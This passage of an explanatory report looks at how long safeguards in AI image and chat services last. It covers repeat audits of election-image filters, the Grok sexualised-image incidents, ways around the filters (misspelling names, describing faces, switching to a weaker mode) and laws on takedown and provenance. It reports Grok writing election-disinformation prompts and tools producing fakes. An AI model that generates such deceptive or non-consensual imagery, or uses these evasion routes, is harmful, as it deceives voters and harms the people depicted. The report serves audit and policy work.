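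The monitor has at least two entries on Grok, one for the January wave and another for Reuters' follow-up test, so a count of entries partly measures how often a story returned to the news. The summaries can also be inaccurate. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives the total as around 3 million non-consensual images, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate never tried to determine consent. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) attributes the results of the Reuters test to an AI system that bypasses safeguards, but the reporters had simply asked for the images. Anyone sorting incidents by cause from these summaries would probably misclassify that one as evasion.

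### Why the causes remain uncounted

News reports rarely name the tool used to make a picture because the picture seldom reveals it. Provenance labels can help, but a screenshot loses the record attached to the file, and many open models add no label at all. The person who made the picture is usually anonymous, may have used several tools, and has no reason to say how they made it. Reporters usually start with the person in the picture and the account that posted it, which is sensible because readers need to know about those.

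Cases where the tool is known are unusual. Grok posted its pictures from its own account. Journalists found the Telegram group where people were discussing Designer. In the third case, Microsoft could inspect its own systems. All three involve hosted services. An open model on a home computer leaves no such evidence, so the record probably understates the role of open models, perhaps by a lot.

Suppose a database holds 100 fakes, investigators have identified the tool and the cause for 20, and 8 of those 20 came from evaded filters. The true share of fakes that came from evaded filters could be as low as 8%, if none of the other 80 did, or as high as 88%, if all of them did. Assuming that the unknown cases resemble the known ones gives 40%, but that is hard to defend when investigators could identify the known cases because a hosted service was involved.

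The answer also depends on whether one counts incidents, pictures or views. The Swift images and the Grok wave are each one incident. The pictures from Grok's eleven days would outnumber nearly everything else, and most of them were made with almost no filter in place. A single Swift image could have more views than thousands of Grok's combined. Someone arguing for stricter rules and someone arguing for better filters could each choose the unit that supports their case.

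Outsiders face obstacles in gathering better data. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, complains that X blocked its research into sexualised images on the platform. Testing for the worst material can be a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers and colleagues that US law has no exception for people who produce illegal imagery to test a model, and she has proposed a legal safe harbour for good-faith testers. Without one, companies and researchers can test only indirectly whether a model will produce sexual images of children, a limit that does not hold back people trying to make them.

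## How long does a fix last, and which defences hold up?

Most of the fixes that outsiders have checked more than once had failed, at least partly, within about six months. The evidence is thin because auditors rarely test the same service twice, and a single audit cannot show whether a fix lasted. Three groups have retested services with requests about elections, two in 2024 and one in 2026.

### Eighteen weeks of the same requests

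In the most thorough attempt, Greene and colleagues sent the same 400 requests every week from August 4 to November 30, 2024, to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI. They started with 200 headlines from that summer about eight politicians, including Trump, Harris and Biden, taken from news sites of high and low quality. A language model turned each headline into a request for a photograph, then wrote a second version with the same meaning. The requests were therefore close to what people were already arguing about, unlike some scenes that auditors invent.

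Over the whole period OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. OpenAI and Stability AI had similar overall rates but very different weekly ones. OpenAI generally blocked between 15% and 20%. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64%, roughly 85 times the rate of the week before. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the vote. At 64%, those four weeks account for about 1,020 of the 1,063 requests that Stability AI blocked in eighteen weeks.

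During the increase, which lasted about a month, Stability AI blocked 96% of the requests about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its policy that would explain this. The company evidently could refuse nearly every request for a picture of a candidate.

Someone testing Stability AI in mid-October 2024 would have found almost no filter, but two weeks later they would have found the strictest of the three services. An auditor who tested a service once every six months, on a random date, would have only about a 15% chance (4 weeks out of 26) of catching a four-week block.

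The number of requests OpenAI blocked stayed steady, but which ones it blocked varied. Greene and colleagues found that when OpenAI blocked one version of a request, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time, not far above its overall block rate of 17%. They think OpenAI's automatic rewriting of requests caused this. When Stability AI blocked one version, it blocked the other 96% of the time, presumably because both versions kept the politician's name. Across all three services, only three requests were blocked in every week of the study.

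OpenAI's protection still lasted better than Stability AI's, because most of it came from removing politicians' names rather than blocking. However, Greene and colleagues did not judge the finished pictures, so some may still have looked like the real politicians. OpenAI has since dropped this approach.

### Midjourney's block on two names

In March 2024, Midjourney began to block requests about Biden and Trump, the two expected presidential candidates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested the block a few months later. According to its report *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), Midjourney still made misleading pictures of the two men in 50% of tests. CCDH also tested requests about three European leaders. Overall, Midjourney failed in 40% of cases and ChatGPT in about 3%, according to an AFP report in Dawn.

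The testers got past Midjourney's block in some cases by making a trivial typographical change and in others by describing a candidate's appearance instead of using the name. A filter that matches spellings can be evaded in both ways.

Before the block, CCDH (2024) obtained misleading pictures of the two candidates in 13 of 20 runs (65%). With only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, so a later score of 50% could mean that the block made little difference to testers who were willing to reword their requests. The two tests also used different requests. The block presumably stopped people who typed a candidate's name once and gave up, but neither test counted them.

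ChatGPT's much lower rate fits Greene and colleagues' finding a few months later that OpenAI was removing names as well as blocking requests. Midjourney seems to have relied on blocking the words.

Midjourney may have repaired the filter afterwards. In NewsGuard's August 2024 test, Midjourney refused every request for a picture of Biden or Trump. Alternatively, NewsGuard may have asked more plainly than CCDH had.

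### The Brennan Center's two rounds

The only repeat test of several current services comes from the Brennan Center, which ran its main study between February and August 2026 and repeated the image part in October. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described its design to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers picked false stories that return at every American election, such as secret ballot dumps and officials covering up fraud. They asked the major chatbots to write 100 prompts for pictures and other media that would make such stories believable. Most chatbots refused, saying they couldn't help spread disinformation.

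Grok wrote the prompts, and in an early run its reply included a remark that election disinformation wasn't on its list of forbidden activities. The researchers repeated the request several times, and in a recent run the reply left out that remark, but Grok still wrote all the prompts. Anyone who compared only the wording of the replies might have thought the rule had changed.

The researchers then gave the prompts to image, video and audio tools, and every tool made some convincing fakes. According to Ahmed, the fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive.

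In October the researchers retested the same six generators with the image prompts. OpenAI's had clearly improved, two had got worse and the rest had changed little (Ahmed and Doyle; EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026).

ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round but now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI had also closed a gap between ChatGPT's fast and slow modes. In the first round, the slower, more deliberate mode refused to forge a Homeland Security memo, offered a copy marked as fictional instead, and wouldn't remove the mark. The fast mode removed it on request. By October, the fast mode drew the memo as a cartoon and the slow mode refused to make it at all.

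Gemini's pictures had become more realistic, and they no longer carried the visible watermark that Google had added in the spring. They still had an invisible watermark, which helps fact-checkers who run the pictures through a detection tool but not voters who see them while scrolling.

Meta AI made a fake draft executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. A single different answer is weak evidence that the filter changed. If a service grants a request half the time, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that it will refuse in one round and comply in the next, even with the same filter. Repeating each request ten times per round would distinguish a real change from chance.

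These requests mostly concerned election scenes and official documents, not recognisable people, so they are better evidence of how long safeguards last than of how services treat a likeness. A company could enforce its election rules less strictly while keeping its ban on sexual pictures of real people, or the reverse. The tests involved real people's likenesses mainly when tools added officials the prompts hadn't asked for.

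### Three reasons protection fades

If a service refuses a request in spring and grants it in autumn, there are at least three possible causes. They look the same to the user but need different remedies.

Sometimes the company loosens or withdraws the rule. Stability AI's block ended two weeks after the 2024 election, and OpenAI's ban on depicting public figures ended in March 2025. Gemini's missing watermark is probably another example, since somebody at Google must have decided whether to print it. Voluntary promises can lapse too. Before the 2024 elections, AI companies signed an accord in Munich about protecting elections from AI fakes. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that there had been no recent reporting on whether the companies kept their promises. Better filters can't prevent these changes, because the filter is doing what the company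 now wants.

Elsewhere the rule stays the same and users learn to get round it. Midjourney's block is the clearest case, and Grok's users did the same after xAI's pledges in January 2026. Workarounds spread easily, so a filter that checks wording tends to get weaker even if nobody changes it. The company has to keep repairing it or check something harder to disguise.

A company can also release a new model, mode or app without the old protection. ChatGPT's fast mode had less of it than the slow one, and Grok's separate app lacked the limits that X had imposed on Grok's public account. Users can then avoid a filter by switching to the less protected version. The remedy is to test each new release, before it goes out, on every request that an earlier version was changed to refuse. This is routine and takes less work than the other remedies.

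| Service | What the first tests found | What later tests found | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, 2024 (Greene and colleagues) | Blocked almost no requests about politicians until late October | Blocked about 64% from two weeks before the election until two weeks after it, then stopped | Company introduced the block, then withdrew it |
| Midjourney, 2024 (CCDH) | Misleading candidate pictures in 65% of runs, before the March block | 50% of tests, after the block | Workarounds |
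| ChatGPT, 2026 (Ahmed) | Fast mode undid the slow mode's safeguard | Both modes held | One mode lacked the check, and OpenAI added it |
| Gemini, 2026 (EconoTimes) | Visible watermark | Invisible watermark only | Probably the company's choice |
| Meta AI, 2026 (EconoTimes) | Refused a fake executive order | Made it | Unclear: new rule, new model or chance |

Two tests can show only that a service changed at some point between them. Meta AI's refusal could have disappeared in May or in early October, so we can conclude only that it disappeared within six months. Greene and colleagues could date Stability AI's change to a single week because they tested weekly. That makes their method the best one for future audits to follow, even though all the services have changed since.

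The October results don't show how long ChatGPT's recent improvement will last. OpenAI published its cartoon rule as part of its safeguards for the 2026 elections. Given what happened at Stability AI, it makes sense to test ChatGPT again now that the midterms are over.

### What each defence asks of an evader

The work needed to get past a defence is a better guide to how long it will last than its failure rate in a single week.

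An output check is the hardest defence to evade, because rewording the request doesn't disguise the picture. None of the repeat tests isolates an output check, so its advantage over time is inferred from how it works and from one-off tests. The Brennan Center's results give another reason to use one, because a check on the request would have missed the real officials and government seals that tools added unasked. Output checks still need updating, because a list of protected faces goes out of date with every primary election.

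Applying the same rules in every mode removes the easiest way around a filter, which is to try another version of the same product. The evidence for this is direct but comes from only one company. ChatGPT's safeguard on forged memos failed while one mode lacked it and worked in October, when both modes had it. Ahmed argues that enforcing an existing policy at every tier should be an industry standard. Safeguards also differ between text and images. All six chatbots in the first part of the Brennan study rejected false claims about elections in writing, even under pressure, yet every image tool would illustrate such claims. The companies had evidently put more work into safeguards for text than for images.

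It is less clear whether a service should refuse a request or grant a milder version of it. A substitution can be easy to undo, as when Gemini put back the ballots that Runway had left out, or when ChatGPT's fast mode took the label off the forged memo. But the company that improved most between the two rounds did so largely by substituting cartoons. Substitutions differ in how much of the picture someone would have to change to undo them. Removing a label takes one small edit, while turning a cartoon into a photograph means redrawing the whole picture. Image editors can do that too, as ChatGPT did for Pearl, so a cartoon only works as a safeguard if the service also refuses to convert it. Before counting a substitution as a safeguard, a company could ask its own product to undo it.

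Refusing a request outright leaves users with no image to alter, but it also blocks satirists. Refusal suits requests with few legitimate uses, such as those for forged government orders or sexual pictures of real people. For a comic picture of Senator Wrenfield dropping a ballot box, a drawing that can't be converted into a realistic photo seems better.

Limits on attempts and account bans make evasion slower and more expensive, but none of the repeat tests measures their effect. The nearest evidence concerns text. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories for outlets around the world, according to Ahmed. The case shows that a company can find a pattern across requests that look harmless individually. Legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories, so the ban limited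 the operation but did not prevent it.

When a generator requires a person's consent before depicting them, an evader has to impersonate that person, and rewording the prompt doesn't help. Sora's cameos worked this way. They withstood the Tow Center's test for CJR, but Reality Defender got past them. The Tow Center tested only once and OpenAI closed Sora after seven months, so there is too little evidence to judge how long such a barrier would last. Workarounds are harder to reuse, though, because imitating one person's face and voice doesn't help with anyone else's.

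Removal after publication can't prevent the first copy, but it is the only one of these defences that still works when someone made the picture with an open model at home. That is probably why American lawmakers have relied on it.

### What the law now requires

A legal duty has one clear advantage over a company's own rule, because the company can't drop the duty when an election is over. But the duties in force in late 2026 mostly concern what happens after somebody has made a picture.

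In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on May 19, 2025, and gave platforms a year to prepare, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*. The FTC has enforced the platform rules since May 19, 2026. Platforms must remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. The rules cover deepfakes as well as real photographs. The Act also makes publishing such images a crime, with particular attention to images of minors, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #492* (2026).

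A request is valid if it carries a signature from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them, enough information to find the picture, a short statement of good-faith belief that the person didn't consent, and contact details. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists these elements and notes that platforms must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but that how far those efforts must go isn't settled. Because the duty covers only identical copies, the victim has to report any newly generated picture of them separately.

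A platform that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation, according to the FTC (2026). If a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a doubtful complaint is valid and that the FTC will act, leaving the picture up has an expected cost of about $530, while deleting it costs almost nothing. One expert told CyberScoop that the fines give platforms a strong incentive to remove whatever comes down "the complaint line". Platforms can therefore over-block after publication too, and somebody could use false complaints to take down lawful pictures.

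The FTC also treats some makers of fakes as platforms. The Act covers services that regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. On that basis, the FTC has drafted a warning letter for "nudify" sites, which undress people in photographs. Since September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) has told victims to report any platform that misses the 48-hour deadline. None of this requires a generator to refuse a request, and the number of complaints would not show how many pictures a better filter would have stopped.

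The Act's removal rules also cover only intimate content, so they give nobody the right to have a fake photograph of Senator Wrenfield taking a bribe, or an image of a counterfeit can of Plumfizz, taken down. Removing such fakes depends mainly on the platform's own policies. According to EconoTimes, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that platforms had moved some election oversight from professional staff to automated systems and users.

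California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires companies to attach provenance data to the images their tools generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. Norden told Hendrix that the data doesn't have to be readable by other companies' tools, so a person may need to try several detectors to check one picture.

In the Brennan Center's main study, an early test, most chatbots failed to recognise AI-made pictures, including some of their own, and some attributed the fakes to real photographers. After the law took effect, Gemini was the only chatbot tested that checked the label. It became better at identifying fakes and warned users that a missing label proved nothing. Two months later, most chatbots still weren't checking for the labels, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*.

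Shared technology may do more than the law. Google's SynthID watermark can survive a screenshot, according to OpenAI, which now uses it and has built a public page for checking its own images. The audio company ElevenLabs and the Korean internet company Kakao are also adopting SynthID, but Indicator notes that some websites already claim to remove it. If those claims are true, workarounds will be a continuing problem for labels, as they are for filters.

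Minnesota banned "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) condemns both the apps and Grok's role in undressing people in images, but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad. Unlike the federal removal rules, such a ban would apply when an image is created, but a broad definition can also cover ordinary editing software.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 14, 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of someone without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. In 2026, EU legislators also took up a ban on the tools that make them, as an amendment to the AI Act.
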